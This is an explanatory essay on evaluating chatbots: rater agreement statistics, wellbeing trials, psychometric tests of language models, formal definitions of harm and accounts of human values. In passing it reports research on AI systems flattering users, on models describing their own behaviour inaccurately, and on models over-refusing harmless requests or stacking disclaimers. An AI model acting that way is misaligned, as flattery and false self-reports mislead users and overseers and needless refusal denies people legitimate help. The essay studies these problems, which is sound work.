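The automated evaluation showed the largest improvement, with the failure rate falling from 50% to 3%, a 94% reduction. The experts found a much smaller improvement, but they compared the update with a different older model, so the gap doesn't prove that the automated grader was too lenient. It does mean that the 97% pass rate should not stand in for the clinicians' judgement, because it measures how often responses satisfied a grader applying OpenAI's own definition.

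The clinicians also disagreed among themselves. Across the three subjects combined, they agreed on whether a response was desirable 71% to 77% of the time, which OpenAI calls "fair" reliability. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, also depends on the share of responses they judged desirable. At 74% agreement, the middle of the range, kappa is 0.48 if each clinician judges half the responses desirable, because chance agreement is then 50%. If each judges 80% desirable, chance agreement rises to 68% and kappa falls to 0.19.

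| Observed agreement | Kappa if raters call 50% good | Kappa if raters call 80% good |
|---|---|---|
| 71% | 0.42 | 0.09 |
| 74% | 0.48 | 0.19 |
| 77% | 0.54 | 0.28 |

OpenAI doesn't report kappa or the share of responses the clinicians approved, so the true kappa could be anywhere in the table or outside it. But even 77% agreement cannot produce a kappa of 0.6, the conventional threshold for substantial agreement.

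The disagreement also limits how closely any automated grader can match individual clinicians. Suppose that 85% of clinicians favour one verdict on each response and 15% favour the other. Two clinicians chosen at random will agree about 74% of the time (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15). A perfect grader that always gave the majority verdict would still differ from a randomly chosen clinician 15% of the time. If some responses divided clinicians more than others, but average agreement stayed at 74%, the grader would differ from them more often.

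These figures cannot show why the clinicians disagreed. Some may have applied the guidance carelessly, and better instructions would help with that. Others may have applied it carefully but held different views about what is good for a lonely person. OpenAI could find out by asking the same clinicians to rate the same responses again a month later. If they nearly always repeated their own ratings but still disagreed with one another, carelessness would be an unlikely explanation.

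OpenAI's results show a change in the model's behaviour that was large by the company's own definition. They don't show whether attached users became less lonely, saw more of their friends or were happier. The lonely man might phone an old friend after reading the new reply, which would be good for him on almost any theory of wellbeing. He might also feel rebuffed and move to an app that tells him what he wants to hear.

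### Following users for weeks

To learn which of these happens, researchers have to follow users after the conversation ends. Ruan and colleagues found relatively little research that estimates how chatbots affect people's mental health and flourishing. They describe a 2025 randomized trial by Fang and colleagues that used validated measures of loneliness and human contact. The trial compared ways of using a chatbot, such as by text or by voice, but every group used one, so it could not show whether people would have been better off without it. Anderson and colleagues cite another 2025 study, by Luettgau and colleagues, which found that people readily followed personal advice from AI but their wellbeing did not improve.

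In the most relevant study for the lonely man, published in 2026, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned people to more or less sycophantic chatbots for three weeks. According to Ruan and colleagues, people with the more sycophantic chatbots ended up less satisfied with their in-person social interactions and were more likely to return to the chatbot. A company that judged wellbeing by users' choices would count their return as a success, but these users would probably score lower on VanderWeele's questions about relationships. The choice of measure could therefore decide whether a developer made its chatbot more or less flattering.

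A better trial would randomly assign lonely people to several months with an ordinary chatbot, one that encourages them to see friends, or no chatbot. Researchers would sample their moods, ask how satisfied they were with their lives and count the hours they spent with other people, then publish each result separately. A hedonist and a list theorist could both use the findings, even if they recommended different chatbots.

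## Do personality tests made for people measure anything in language models?

The maker of a companion app will probably want its chatbot to be warm, and the maker of an accounting assistant will want it to be conscientious. Psychologists use similar words for personality traits in people and measure them with questionnaires. Researchers have given the same questionnaires to language models and obtained scores that look much like human ones. What those scores mean depends partly on what the questionnaires measure in people, which psychologists still dispute.

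### How psychologists arrived at five traits

The most widely used account of human personality grew out of the lexical hypothesis. This holds that people coin words for the differences between people that matter to them, so a language should have words for most of the important traits. John (2008) traces the approach to the 1920s and 1930s. In 1936 Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert picked out 4,504 words for stable traits, such as "aggressive" and "sociable", from an English dictionary, and Raymond Cattell later worked with only 35 rating scales.

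Researchers asked people to rate others on such scales and applied factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few underlying dimensions, or factors, behind many correlations. If raters who call someone talkative also tend to call them energetic and sociable, the method groups the three words under one factor. A word's "loading" is the strength of its connection with the factor.

The number of factors depends partly on the researcher's choices. Cattell and Donald Fiske got different results, perhaps because Fiske used only 22 of the 35 scales, or because the two men used different raters or methods of analysis. Johnson (2023) describes how Ernest Tupes and Raymond Christal reanalysed both men's data, together with new ratings of US Air Force personnel, to see whether there were five broad factors or twelve. They settled on five, which psychologists now call the Big Five: extraversion,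 agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness to experience. Goldberg remarks in *The Structure of Phenotypic Personality Traits* that the model owes much of its popularity to critics who tried to replace it and failed.

Michael Ashton and Kibeom Lee argue for six personality factors. Their HEXACO model, published in 2004, draws on studies of several European and Asian languages and adds a factor for honesty and humility. On a six-factor test, a chatbot that charms and flatters users could score high on agreeableness and low on honesty, but a five-factor test has no separate score for honesty.

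Psychologists also disagree about whether traits cause behaviour or only summarize it. If extraversion is a cause, something in a person makes them both talkative and fond of parties. *Modeling Psychological Attributes in Psychology* describes an alternative in which the components of a trait influence each other without a common cause. Someone who enjoys parties might get more practice at talking, and so enjoy parties more. Factor analysis could find an extraversion factor either way, because both processes produce correlated answers.

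In 1968 Walter Mischel challenged the whole approach. Critics in this tradition argued that correlations between personality and behaviour, or between a person's behaviour in two situations, seldom exceed 0.30, or 0.40 at most, according to W. W. Norton's *The Person-Situation Debate*. Seymour Epstein and other defenders of traits replied that a single act is a poor sample of how someone behaves. If a trait correlates at *r* with behaviour on one occasion, and behaviour on any two occasions correlates at *c*, then the trait's correlation with average behaviour over *n* occasions is

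r × √(n / (1 + (n − 1) × c))

With *r* at 0.30 and *c* at 0.15, the correlation with the average of 20 occasions is 0.68. Traits can therefore predict how people behave in general but predict little of what they will do in one meeting. Mischel and Yuichi Shoda later proposed that people also have stable patterns that depend on the situation, such as being warm with friends and cold with strangers.

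### Why a model's score needs a further argument

Even a perfect test of human personality might not work on a model. Psychologists choose a questionnaire's items by studying how people answer them, and a score is informative because people's answers reflect the trait. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in the position paper *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, write the relationship for each item as a line:

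answer = baseline + loading × trait level + error

Measurement invariance means that the relationship between a trait and test answers is the same in both populations. In William Meredith's strict definition from 1993, members of two groups who have the same trait level must have the same probability of giving each answer. A weaker version requires only equal loadings. Without evidence of some form of invariance, an answer of 4 from a model may not measure what a 4 from a person measures.

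A personality test might include the item "I value cooperation over competition", rated from 1 (very inaccurate) to 5 (very accurate). If the baseline for people is 1 and the loading is 0.75, somebody with an agreeableness of 4 will answer 4 on average, and somebody with a 2 will answer 2.5. A model with a baseline of 4 and a loading of 0 will also answer 4, but it would give the same answer at any level of agreeableness, or if it had no such trait.

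The model may give that answer because it tends to agree with any statement. Questionnaires guard against this with reversed items, such as "I would rather win than help", which testers score by subtracting the answer from 6. A model that answers 4 to both items gets a 4 and a 2, which average 3. That looks like an ordinary person's score, since human averages ranged from 2.89 to 3.66 across the five traits in one sample that Sühr and colleagues cite. Training may instead have taught the model to produce socially desirable text. Reversed items cannot detect this, because the model would answer 4 to the first item and 2 to the reversed one, and score a consistent 4.

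*Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023), an earlier study from the same research group, tested for measurement invariance and found that the factor loadings differed substantially between models' answers and people's. Either the models of the time did not have human personality or the tests measured something else in them.

### The best evidence for the tests

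In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues make the most thorough case for using the tests. They gave 18 models two Big Five questionnaires, with 300 and 44 items, and 11 tests of related characteristics such as aggression. To get enough variation for statistical analysis, they presented each item in 1,250 prompts, which combined 50 short biographies ("I like to remodel homes") with different instructions and answer formats.

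Models trained to follow instructions did well, especially large ones. Google's Flan-PaLM 62B had reliability scores in the mid to high 0.90s, while the version without this training was unreliable. Scores on the two questionnaires correlated at 0.90 on average for the largest Flan-PaLM model and for GPT-4o, which is good convergent validity. The researchers could also set a trait to one of nine levels by describing a character with phrases such as "a bit talkative" or "extremely talkative". In 11 of 12 models, the requested level correlated with the questionnaire score at 0.80 or more on average.

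Four models wrote social-media posts in character, and separate software rated the personality in the text. The models' questionnaire scores correlated with these ratings at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people.

The prompts may explain most of this impressive result. Every questionnaire score and every set of posts came from a prompt that described a character. If the requested trait level correlated at 0.9 with the questionnaire scores and 0.75 with the posts, and nothing else connected them, the scores and posts would still correlate at about 0.68 (0.9 × 0.75). The experiment therefore shows that the models could play the same character in two kinds of text, but not that a questionnaire can reveal how an assistant behaves when nobody has assigned it a character.

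### What models report and what they do

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik et al., 2025) compared 12 models' questionnaire answers with their behaviour. In a card game, the models weighed gains against losses. In a test of sycophancy, they answered moral dilemmas and then saw them again with a user's contrary opinion. Other tasks measured stereotyping and whether the models' confidence matched their accuracy. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% were in the same direction as in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

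The team also told models to be agreeable. A rise of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that a model had received this instruction by about 52 (a logistic regression coefficient of 3.95). The same rise in sycophancy multiplied the odds by 1.03 (a coefficient of 0.03). The effect on sycophancy varied with the wording of the instruction but was always small.

A company that wants warmth without sycophancy might welcome that result. But training may have different effects from a prompt. Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Hafner and Luc Rocher found in a 2026 *Nature* paper that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. In *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025) report that shaping personality through prompts also affects both capabilities and safety.

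As Mischel pointed out, broad traits predict single behaviours poorly in people, so the fault may lie with the Big Five rather than the models. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 11 models with questions about specific behaviour, such as how carefully the model intended to play the card game. In people, stated intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47.

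| Task | Questions and task in one conversation | In separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Stereotyping | −0.59 | −0.66 |

Specific questions predicted behaviour much better than the Big Five, whose best correlations on the first three tasks were 0.06 to 0.07. But for sycophancy, the correlation disappeared when the task was given in a new conversation. The models' questionnaire answers stayed fairly similar while their behaviour changed, which suggests that the questions had influenced the behaviour they were supposed to predict. On stereotyping, stronger stated intentions to be unbiased correlated with more biased answers. Only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive overall correlation when the questionnaire and task were in separate conversations.

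These correlations compare runs of the same model under different settings and system prompts, but a buyer wants to know whether a model that describes itself as cautious is more cautious than competing models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) makes that comparison with a questionnaire written for language models, covering habits such as refusing harmless requests and adding disclaimers. The answers formed five highly reliable factors. Contreras then had 151 people rate samples of the models' ordinary responses.

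The models' self-descriptions correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09 on average. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Wordiness was a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40. The human ratings correlated at 0.51 with those of a panel of AI judges, so the raters were not just guessing. With 25 models, the estimate for any one trait is imprecise, but the average is low enough to make a strong general link unlikely.

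Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, found a similar gap in advice. They turned questionnaire items into 2,262 dilemmas, each with two possible actions, and asked ten people to choose between them. In one dilemma, a user has five minutes to buy a cheap trip to Iceland but hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. All ten people preferred waiting, but Grok 4 advised booking.

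All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, but most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time on dilemmas that divided people. These recommendations alone are weak evidence of impulsiveness, because many people chose the same actions and the researchers had told the models to commit to one option. The more informative result is that self-ratings often failed to predict which models would give more impulsive advice.

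### The case against human tests, and the replies

Sühr and colleagues call it an "ontological error" to treat a model's score on a human test as a measurement of the human trait. They object that researchers assume the trait carries over without testing the assumption, and that many studies could hardly have refuted it. If a model's average score resembles the human average, researchers can call the model human-like, and if it doesn't, they can say the model has a different personality. Sühr and colleagues don't claim to prove that models lack personality.

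Some researchers want tests for traits on which models differ. Anxiety might not be a meaningful trait for a model, and other useful traits might have no human counterpart. Researchers would also have to decide what counts as an individual. Serapio-García and colleagues treated 1,250 prompts to one model much like a population of people, whereas Contreras treated each of 25 models as one individual. "Reliable" therefore means something different in the two studies.

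*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) rejects the demand for measurement invariance as "trivial and irrelevant". Human racial and cultural groups often fail the same check, and we can hardly expect a model to resemble people more closely than groups of people resemble each other. This is a good reason not to treat a failed check as proof that a model cannot imitate human personality. But when a test works differently in two human groups, psychologists have reason to distrust comparisons between the groups' scores, and the same caution applies to models.

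A better reply is to judge a test by what it predicts. Gregory Serapio-García defends the method this way in *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits* (St John's College, Cambridge), saying that it lets researchers check how well an evaluation predicts real-world behaviour. If questionnaire scores did predict behaviour, a developer could use them without knowing whether they measured personality. By that standard, the later studies are evidence against relying on questionnaires for ordinary assistants. Contreras's results also show that replacing human traits with AI-specific ones is not enough if researchers still rely on models' self-descriptions.

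### Specifying a warm or conscientious assistant

A developer can avoid the dispute by defining the behaviour it wants. For the companion app, "warm" might mean that the chatbot acknowledges distress before giving advice, avoids sarcasm and responds with encouragement when a lonely user mentions seeing a friend. For the accounting assistant, "conscientious" might mean that it completes every requested step, checks its totals and reports anything it could not finish. These definitions leave out much of what the words mean when they describe people, but colleagues and customers can see what they include and argue about it.

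The developer can then write realistic conversations in which the model can show or omit each behaviour, much as Taubenfeld and colleagues did with their dilemmas. Each test should run in a fresh conversation, with no personality questions beforehand. The tests should also cover behaviour that training for warmth might damage, such as correcting a user who is wrong.

Results for each kind of situation are more useful than one overall score. Suppose a chatbot responds warmly in 95% of ordinary conversations but only 40% of disagreements, and a tenth of conversations involve a disagreement. Its overall score would be about 90%, which would hide its lack of warmth in most disagreements. Testing 200 independent conversations of each kind would give each result a margin of error of at most about 7 percentage points.

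People should rate at least a sample of the responses. In Contreras's study, models' descriptions of their own responsiveness, a broad trait close to helpfulness, correlated at 0.53 with AI judges' ratings but only 0.18 with human ratings. A developer who checked a questionnaire only against AI judges might wrongly conclude that it worked. With human ratings, the developer could report, for example, that its chatbot encouraged users to see friends in 93% of test conversations. Customers could check that claim whether or not they believe models have personalities.

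## What counts as harm, and whose judgement sets the label?

A developer can replace "warm" with a list of behaviours and let customers judge the list, but "harmful" is harder to replace because laws and safety policies use the word itself. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) points out that the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act used "harm" or "harmful" more than 25 times, and that people the Commission consulted asked for a definition. Philosophers have not agreed on a definition that the Commission could adopt.

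### Would you have been better off?

The most widely held view of harm is the counterfactual comparative account, under which an event harms a person if and only if that person would have been better off had the event not occurred. A broken leg counts as a harm because the person would have been better off without it.

The account has a problem with what philosophers call pre-emption, where a second cause would have done the same damage if the first had not. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) discusses an example in which Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. Bob would have lost his clubs anyway, so the account implies that Alice didn't harm him.

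The account also counts some acts as harmful that seem harmless. Suppose Alice thinks about giving Bob a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Bob would have been better off with the clubs, so the account implies that she harmed him. Most people would say that she only failed to benefit him.

In LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), Adam Wingårdh argues that the counterfactual account fails in ordinary cases too. Wingårdh claims that in most of them, it is neither true that the victim would have been better off without the harm nor true that the victim would not have been. If that is right, defenders cannot save the account with small repairs for odd cases like those of the thieves and golf clubs.

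### The rival accounts

Causal accounts hold that an event harms people by causing them to be in a bad state. These accounts correctly count the theft as a harm, since Alice caused Bob's loss. But supporters have to say what makes a state bad, and Johansson and Risberg give counterexamples to each main answer in *A Simple Analysis of Harm*. If the state must be bad in itself, killing someone painlessly is usually harmless, because being dead is arguably not bad in itself. If the victim must be worse off than before, a mother who drugs her sick son to stop him recovering does him no harm, because he is no sicker than before. If the victim must be worse off than they would be without that state, giving Robin a very good set of golf clubs harms him whenever he would otherwise have received an even better set.

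Non-comparative accounts treat some conditions as harms in themselves. Elizabeth Harman's list includes pain, disease, disability and death. On this view, a rescuer who breaks a drowning woman's arm while pulling her out has harmed her, though she is much better off for the rescue. That fits how a doctor would describe the arm. The view has more difficulty explaining why a thief who takes half of somebody's lottery winnings harms them, since having half a jackpot is not a bad condition. In *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, Unruh concludes that neither comparative nor non-comparative accounts classify all harms correctly, and combines them so that a harm can be either a loss of wellbeing or the presence of ill-being.

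In 2012 Ben Bradley went further, calling harm a "Frankensteinian jumble" and proposing that moral philosophers replace it with better-behaved notions. Johansson and Risberg disagree. They say that to harm someone is simply to affect that person's wellbeing adversely, which gives the intuitive answer in all the cases above. They admit that this account may be less illuminating than its rivals. A developer would find it less illuminating because it offers no procedure for deciding whether a chatbot's answer affected anyone adversely.

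Bradley's proposal has some appeal for engineers, who could count deaths, injuries and lost money without calling any of them harms. But such counts would not separate the deaths a medical system caused from those it failed to prevent, and courts and patients care about that difference.

### Two formal definitions

Two groups tried to make the difference precise enough for a machine. Both use causal models, sets of equations that specify how each variable depends on others. With these equations, a researcher can work out what would have happened if one variable had been different.

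Richens and colleagues keep the counterfactual comparison but make its baseline explicit. The modeller names a default action, and the harm is the utility a person lost compared with what the default would have produced:

harm = max(0, utility under the default action − actual utility)

When the outcome of the default is uncertain, they average over the possible outcomes. Not giving Bob golf clubs is harmless if the default is that Alice keeps them. But if Alice is a shop assistant and Bob has already paid, the default is that she hands them over, so keeping them harms him. For pre-emption, they let the modeller ignore some causal paths. Suppose Alice robs Bob, and Eve would have robbed him if Alice hadn't. If the modeller ignores the effect of Alice's theft on Eve's behaviour, the comparison is with a world in which nobody robs Bob, so Alice's theft counts as harm.

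Beckers and colleagues use a default level of utility instead of a default action. In their definition, an action harms someone if two conditions hold:

1. The person ends up below the default utility.
2. The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

Their test for causation lets the modeller hold other facts fixed as they actually were. Eve didn't in fact rob Bob, so the modeller can hold that fixed, remove Alice's theft and find that Bob keeps his clubs.

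Whether something counts as harm also depends largely on the default. Beckers and colleagues say that a customer who leaves no tip harms an American waiter, who can expect one, but not a waiter in a European country where tips are unusual. They consider this flexibility an advantage and accept that reasonable people may disagree about the default.

They also show how a dispute can depend on which alternatives are considered. A self-driving car finds a stationary car ahead and steers into a safety fence, injuring its passenger, Bob. The manufacturer allowed only two options, hitting the fence or hitting the car, and hitting the car would have injured Bob more. Given only those options, the car harmed Bob, but the manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified. Bob replies that the car could have alerted him and that he would have steered around the obstacle. Adding this third option strengthens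 his complaint, because it would have left him unhurt. The definition narrows the dispute to whether Bob could have reacted in time and whether the manufacturer should have let him try, but it doesn't settle who is right.

### One treatment example, two answers

Richens and colleagues introduced an example that both groups have analysed. A certain disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom then die of the disease. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment 80% survive, but according to Richens and colleagues, doctors systematically prefer Treatment 1.

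With no treatment as the default, their definition counts a patient as harmed if they died after treatment and would have lived without it. Treatment 1 harms no one by this definition. Treatment 2 kills 200 patients in every 1,000, and half of these would have survived the disease, so it harms 100.

*Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) takes the patient being cured as the default and compares each option with all the others. Under this definition, Treatment 2 harms all 200 of the patients it kills, including the 100 who would have died of the disease anyway. Those 100 are in the same position as Bob when Alice robs him before Eve can. Treatment 1 also harms 160 of the 200 patients who die on it, because 80% of them would have survived on Treatment 2. The other 40 would have died whatever the doctor did.

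The same reasoning applies to doing nothing. If the treatments work independently, 92% of the 500 patients who die untreated would have survived on at least one treatment, so withholding treatment harms 460 patients.

| Per 1,000 patients | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 500 | 200 | 200 |
| Harmed, according to Richens and colleagues | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Harmed, according to Beckers and colleagues | 460 | 160 | 200 |

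Both definitions rank Treatment 1 as less harmful than Treatment 2, but they differ on doing nothing. Beckers and colleagues object that if treating nobody harms nobody, a doctor who wants to avoid harm should prefer doing nothing to Treatment 2. The objection is weaker than it looks, because Richens and colleagues don't tell doctors to minimize harm alone, but to subtract a penalty for harm, with strength λ, from the expected utility. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, Treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ and no treatment scores 0.5. Doing nothing scores higher only if λ is above 3, which means weighing harms more than four times as heavily as benefits. Richens and colleagues can also change the default. If clinical guidelines require Treatment 1, withholding it harms the 300 in every 1,000 patients it would have saved.

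The figure of 160 for Treatment 1 is harder to accept. If the hospital ran out of Treatment 2, the figure would fall to zero, although the same patients would die of the same disease. Richens and colleagues reply that people normally call such a treatment less effective, not harmful. They also give a case in which the wrong person is blamed under the rival definition. An officer doesn't swim out to save a drowning soldier, and an enemy sniper shoots the soldier. If the officer had tried, a second sniper would have shot the soldier instead. The officer's decision still counts as a harm under that definition, because the modeller may hold fixed the fact that the second sniper never fired.

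Beckers and colleagues fairly object in return that Richens and colleagues let the modeller choose which causal paths to ignore and give no general rule for choosing. A modeller who already wants a particular verdict can often get it by ignoring the right paths.

The counterfactual definition gives useful results for medical dosing, where a natural default exists. Richens and colleagues applied it to a published model of how patients respond to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, using a dose of zero as the default. Choosing a dose slightly below the most effective one cut expected harm by 90% and reduced the benefit by only 2%.

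### From "demeaning" to a count

Developers who label chatbot outputs as harmful rarely use either definition. They usually write a policy with categories such as hate speech, self-harm and dangerous instructions, then have people or another model classify outputs against it. The categories describe the text, so an output can be labelled harmful without evidence that it left anyone worse off.

Wallach and colleagues work through one such category, text that demeans social groups. They start with every social group and everything "demeaning" might mean. They then choose some groups, for example women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and a definition that covers "dehumanizing or offensive associations" and other threats to people's security or dignity. Raters could still read that in many ways, so the next step is to look in fields such as social psychology and sociolinguistics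 for linguistic patterns that mark demeaning text:

- equating a group with an animal
- calling for a group to be treated like animals
- equating a group with an object
- attributing object-like qualities to a group
- equating a group with a disease or disorder

Annotators count how often each pattern occurs in an output, and the output's score is the total. This is much better than asking "Is this demeaning?", because people who dislike the definition can see what to object to.

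They could object that the score ignores any group the developer didn't choose. Wallach and colleagues note that the patterns also miss common slurs and the habit of calling disabled people "inspirational", which sounds like praise. Adding up the counts also gives every pattern the same weight, so an output with one call to treat a group like animals scores 1, while an output with three clumsy comparisons to furniture scores 3.

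The count can also be too high. A history lesson that quotes wartime propaganda contains the patterns without endorsing them. Wallach and colleagues warn that if the developer uses the scores to suppress text, the system may refuse to help members of these groups write about their own lives.

The developer must also choose the annotators. Sociolinguists are good at spotting the patterns, members of the targeted groups know what it is like to experience them, and crowdworkers are cheap but may need more training.

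### Raters disagree, and not at random

Several large studies have found that people's backgrounds affect what they call harmful. Deepak Kumar and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people in 2021 about comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely to call a randomly chosen comment toxic.

The DICES dataset, which Lora Aroyo and colleagues published in 2023, made it possible to study chatbots in the same way. In one part of it, 123 raters judged the safety of the same 350 conversations, so differences between groups could not come from seeing different conversations. Christopher Homan and colleagues analysed ratings of 1,340 conversations by 252 people and found that combinations of ethnicity, gender and age helped to predict who would call a conversation unsafe. In 2025 Charvi Rastogi and colleagues used 1,000 prompts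 to study judgements of AI-generated images and found differences between demographic groups that varied in size with the content.

Still, a rater's demographic background is a poor guide to how that person will rate. In 2025, Matthias Orlikowski and colleagues trained language models to predict individual people's ratings on five tasks. Most of the improvement came from learning particular raters' habits, and little came from demographic facts. A developer who hires one older woman therefore can't assume that her ratings represent the views of older women. Expertise doesn't remove disagreement either. Clinicians disagreed when rating ChatGPT's replies, and so did the experts who reviewed ImpactBench.

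### Error or a different standard?

Suppose that 60% of raters call a joke about old people harmful. In one pool of raters, everyone is equally unsure, and each has a 60% chance of saying "harmful". In another pool, half the raters are over 60, and 90% of them say "harmful", compared with 30% of the younger half. Overall agreement is the same in both pools, but agreement within and between the age groups is not:

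| Chance that two raters agree | Everyone unsure | Age groups differ |
|---|---|---|
| Any two raters | 52% | 52% |
| Two from the same age group | 52% | 70% |
| Two from different age groups | 52% | 34% |

Reporting only overall agreement hides the difference between these pools, which call for different responses. Hiring more raters makes the majority verdict more stable in the first pool, but in the second the verdict depends on whom the developer hires. If only a fifth of the raters were over 60, the share saying "harmful" would fall to 42%, and the majority would approve the joke.

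Groups of raters may disagree because they have different standards or because one group lacks information. Younger raters, for example, may not recognize an old insult. The developer can explain the word and ask again. If the younger raters change their answers, they lacked information, and better guidelines would have helped. If both groups understand a joke and still disagree about whether a chatbot should tell it, more training would only teach one group to apply the other's standard.

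It helps to ask raters separately what a text says and whether it is acceptable. Careful raters should mostly agree on whether a text compares a group to an animal, but they may disagree on whether it is acceptable in that context. The annotation team is responsible for fixing errors on the first question. Someone with authority over the policy has to settle the second, or decide to keep both answers by training on the disagreement.

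### Could the formal definitions guide the raters?

The formal definitions could improve the questions put to raters. Suppose a user describes a lump and a chatbot advises waiting a month before seeing a doctor. One rater calls the answer harmful because a doctor would have advised an earlier visit. Another calls it harmless because the user had no plans to see anyone. They may agree about the medical facts and differ only in the default they compare the answer with. A guideline to compare it with standard medical advice would remove that disagreement, though someone would have to defend that choice of default.

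However, raters can rarely make the comparison themselves, because they see only the conversation, not what happened next or what would have happened otherwise. Even a rater who knew that a patient had died after Treatment 2 could not tell whether that patient was one of the 100 who would have survived untreated. Investigators of a particular accident are better placed because they can gather evidence about what would have happened otherwise.

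This also limits what a system can learn from ratings. Richens and colleagues prove that if a training signal depends only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome, there is some change in the environment that would make the highest-scoring behaviour needlessly harmful, even if the system retrains. The result covers human feedback of that form and holds whenever the user cares enough about outcomes. It doesn't show that a deployed system is likely to meet such a change.

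Demeaning text poses another difficulty because its effects may be small for each reader but spread over millions. Beckers and colleagues warn against simply adding up individual harms, partly because a policy may place most of them on one group. They suggest adding a penalty when a group's average harm exceeds the population's by more than a set threshold. The developer must list the groups in advance and set both the penalty and the threshold, and so still has to make the choice that Wallach and colleagues described about whom to protect.

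Both definitions also need a utility for each outcome, which neither supplies. Supporters of the counterfactual account often see its neutrality between theories of wellbeing as a strength. De Villiers-Botha (2018), in *Harm*, argues that this neutrality is illusory, because people rely on unstated views about wellbeing when they judge whether someone was harmed. The treatment example hides this problem, since survival is better for the patient under almost every theory.

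Whether a chatbot harms a lonely man who talks to it every evening can depend on the theory of wellbeing used. If the default is his life without the chatbot, a hedonist might put his wellbeing at 0.7 with it and 0.5 without it, so the chatbot does no harm. A list theorist who counts his lost friendships might say 0.4 with it and 0.6 without it, which makes the harm 0.2. The formula works equally well with either pair of numbers, so it can't determine which theory to use.

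To judge whether an action harmed one person compared with a known default, we only need a theory of wellbeing that ranks the two outcomes. Beckers and colleagues' definition of harm also requires a level below which a person is doing unacceptably badly. Measuring the amount of harm requires knowing how far apart the outcomes are, and adding up harms across users requires a common scale for different people. Rival theories agree far more often on rankings than on these levels, distances and scales. Raters could therefore use a shared standard for answers that get people killed, injured or defrauded, but they would first need to be told which theory to apply in the lonely man's case.

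## Are disputes about human values the same kind of problem?

Many researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want them to, describe their goal as building AI that follows human values. But they disagree about what human values are, and experiments can do less to resolve that disagreement than the one about anger. A developer who tries to avoid choosing a theory of wellbeing for the lonely man by building a chatbot that follows human values would face this disagreement instead.

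### What alignment researchers have meant by "human values"

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, asked 500 Americans what a chatbot should consider when it answers a contentious question. In one of the questions, a user says she is a Christian girl considering an abortion and asks what to do. The right answer for a chatbot that follows human values depends on what its developer thinks values are.

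The simplest account identifies human values with revealed preferences, the preferences that people's choices show. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) argues in its favor that the data are available, welfare economists have studied the approach thoroughly, and a system can use it to respond without waiting for instructions. But any set of choices is consistent with many different preferences, so the developer has to add disputable assumptions about how rational people are. Choices also reveal little about rare situations, and the girl may never have faced a decision like this one. Even clear preferences can be a poor guide, because people sometimes want things that harm themselves or others, and people who have always been deprived may have learned to want less. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences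 are not enough.

Informed preferences are what a person would want if they were rational and knew the relevant facts. A chatbot that followed them would not act on the girl's false beliefs about a medical procedure. But developers cannot observe these preferences, so they have to correct the ones they do observe, and the data don't show which corrections are right. A fully informed person may also still have a cruel or pointless aim. Gabriel mentions someone who devotes their life to counting blades of grass, at the expense of their health and relationships. Some philosophers call that irrational, while others think that reason only helps people choose the means to their ends. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) adds that people's preferences can change without becoming better informed, for example when they adopt a new way of life. The developer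 then has to decide whether to serve the earlier preferences or the later ones.

Psychologists have tried to measure values directly. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the best-known theory, by Shalom Schwartz, who treats values as beliefs that are closely linked to emotion and guide action. Schwartz holds that all cultures share a fixed set of basic values, such as tradition and security, but that people rank them differently. A developer could use surveys to compare how whole populations rank these values. But the list is too general to guide a conversation. If the girl ranked tradition first and independence second, the developer still wouldn't know what the chatbot should tell her. Smart and colleagues also cite ethnographic research in which people's values vary more with their circumstances than a fixed list suggests.

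Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from values and reasons, so AI developers should treat preferences as evidence about values rather than as the target. They want each AI system to follow norms suited to its social role, just as a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A general-purpose chatbot would follow the ideal of a good assistant, who admits that some choices are hard, doesn't pretend to know which option is better, and helps the person make an informed decision. They think much current training already works like this. Developers usually ask raters which of two responses is more helpful or less harmful, not which one they would personally like to receive.

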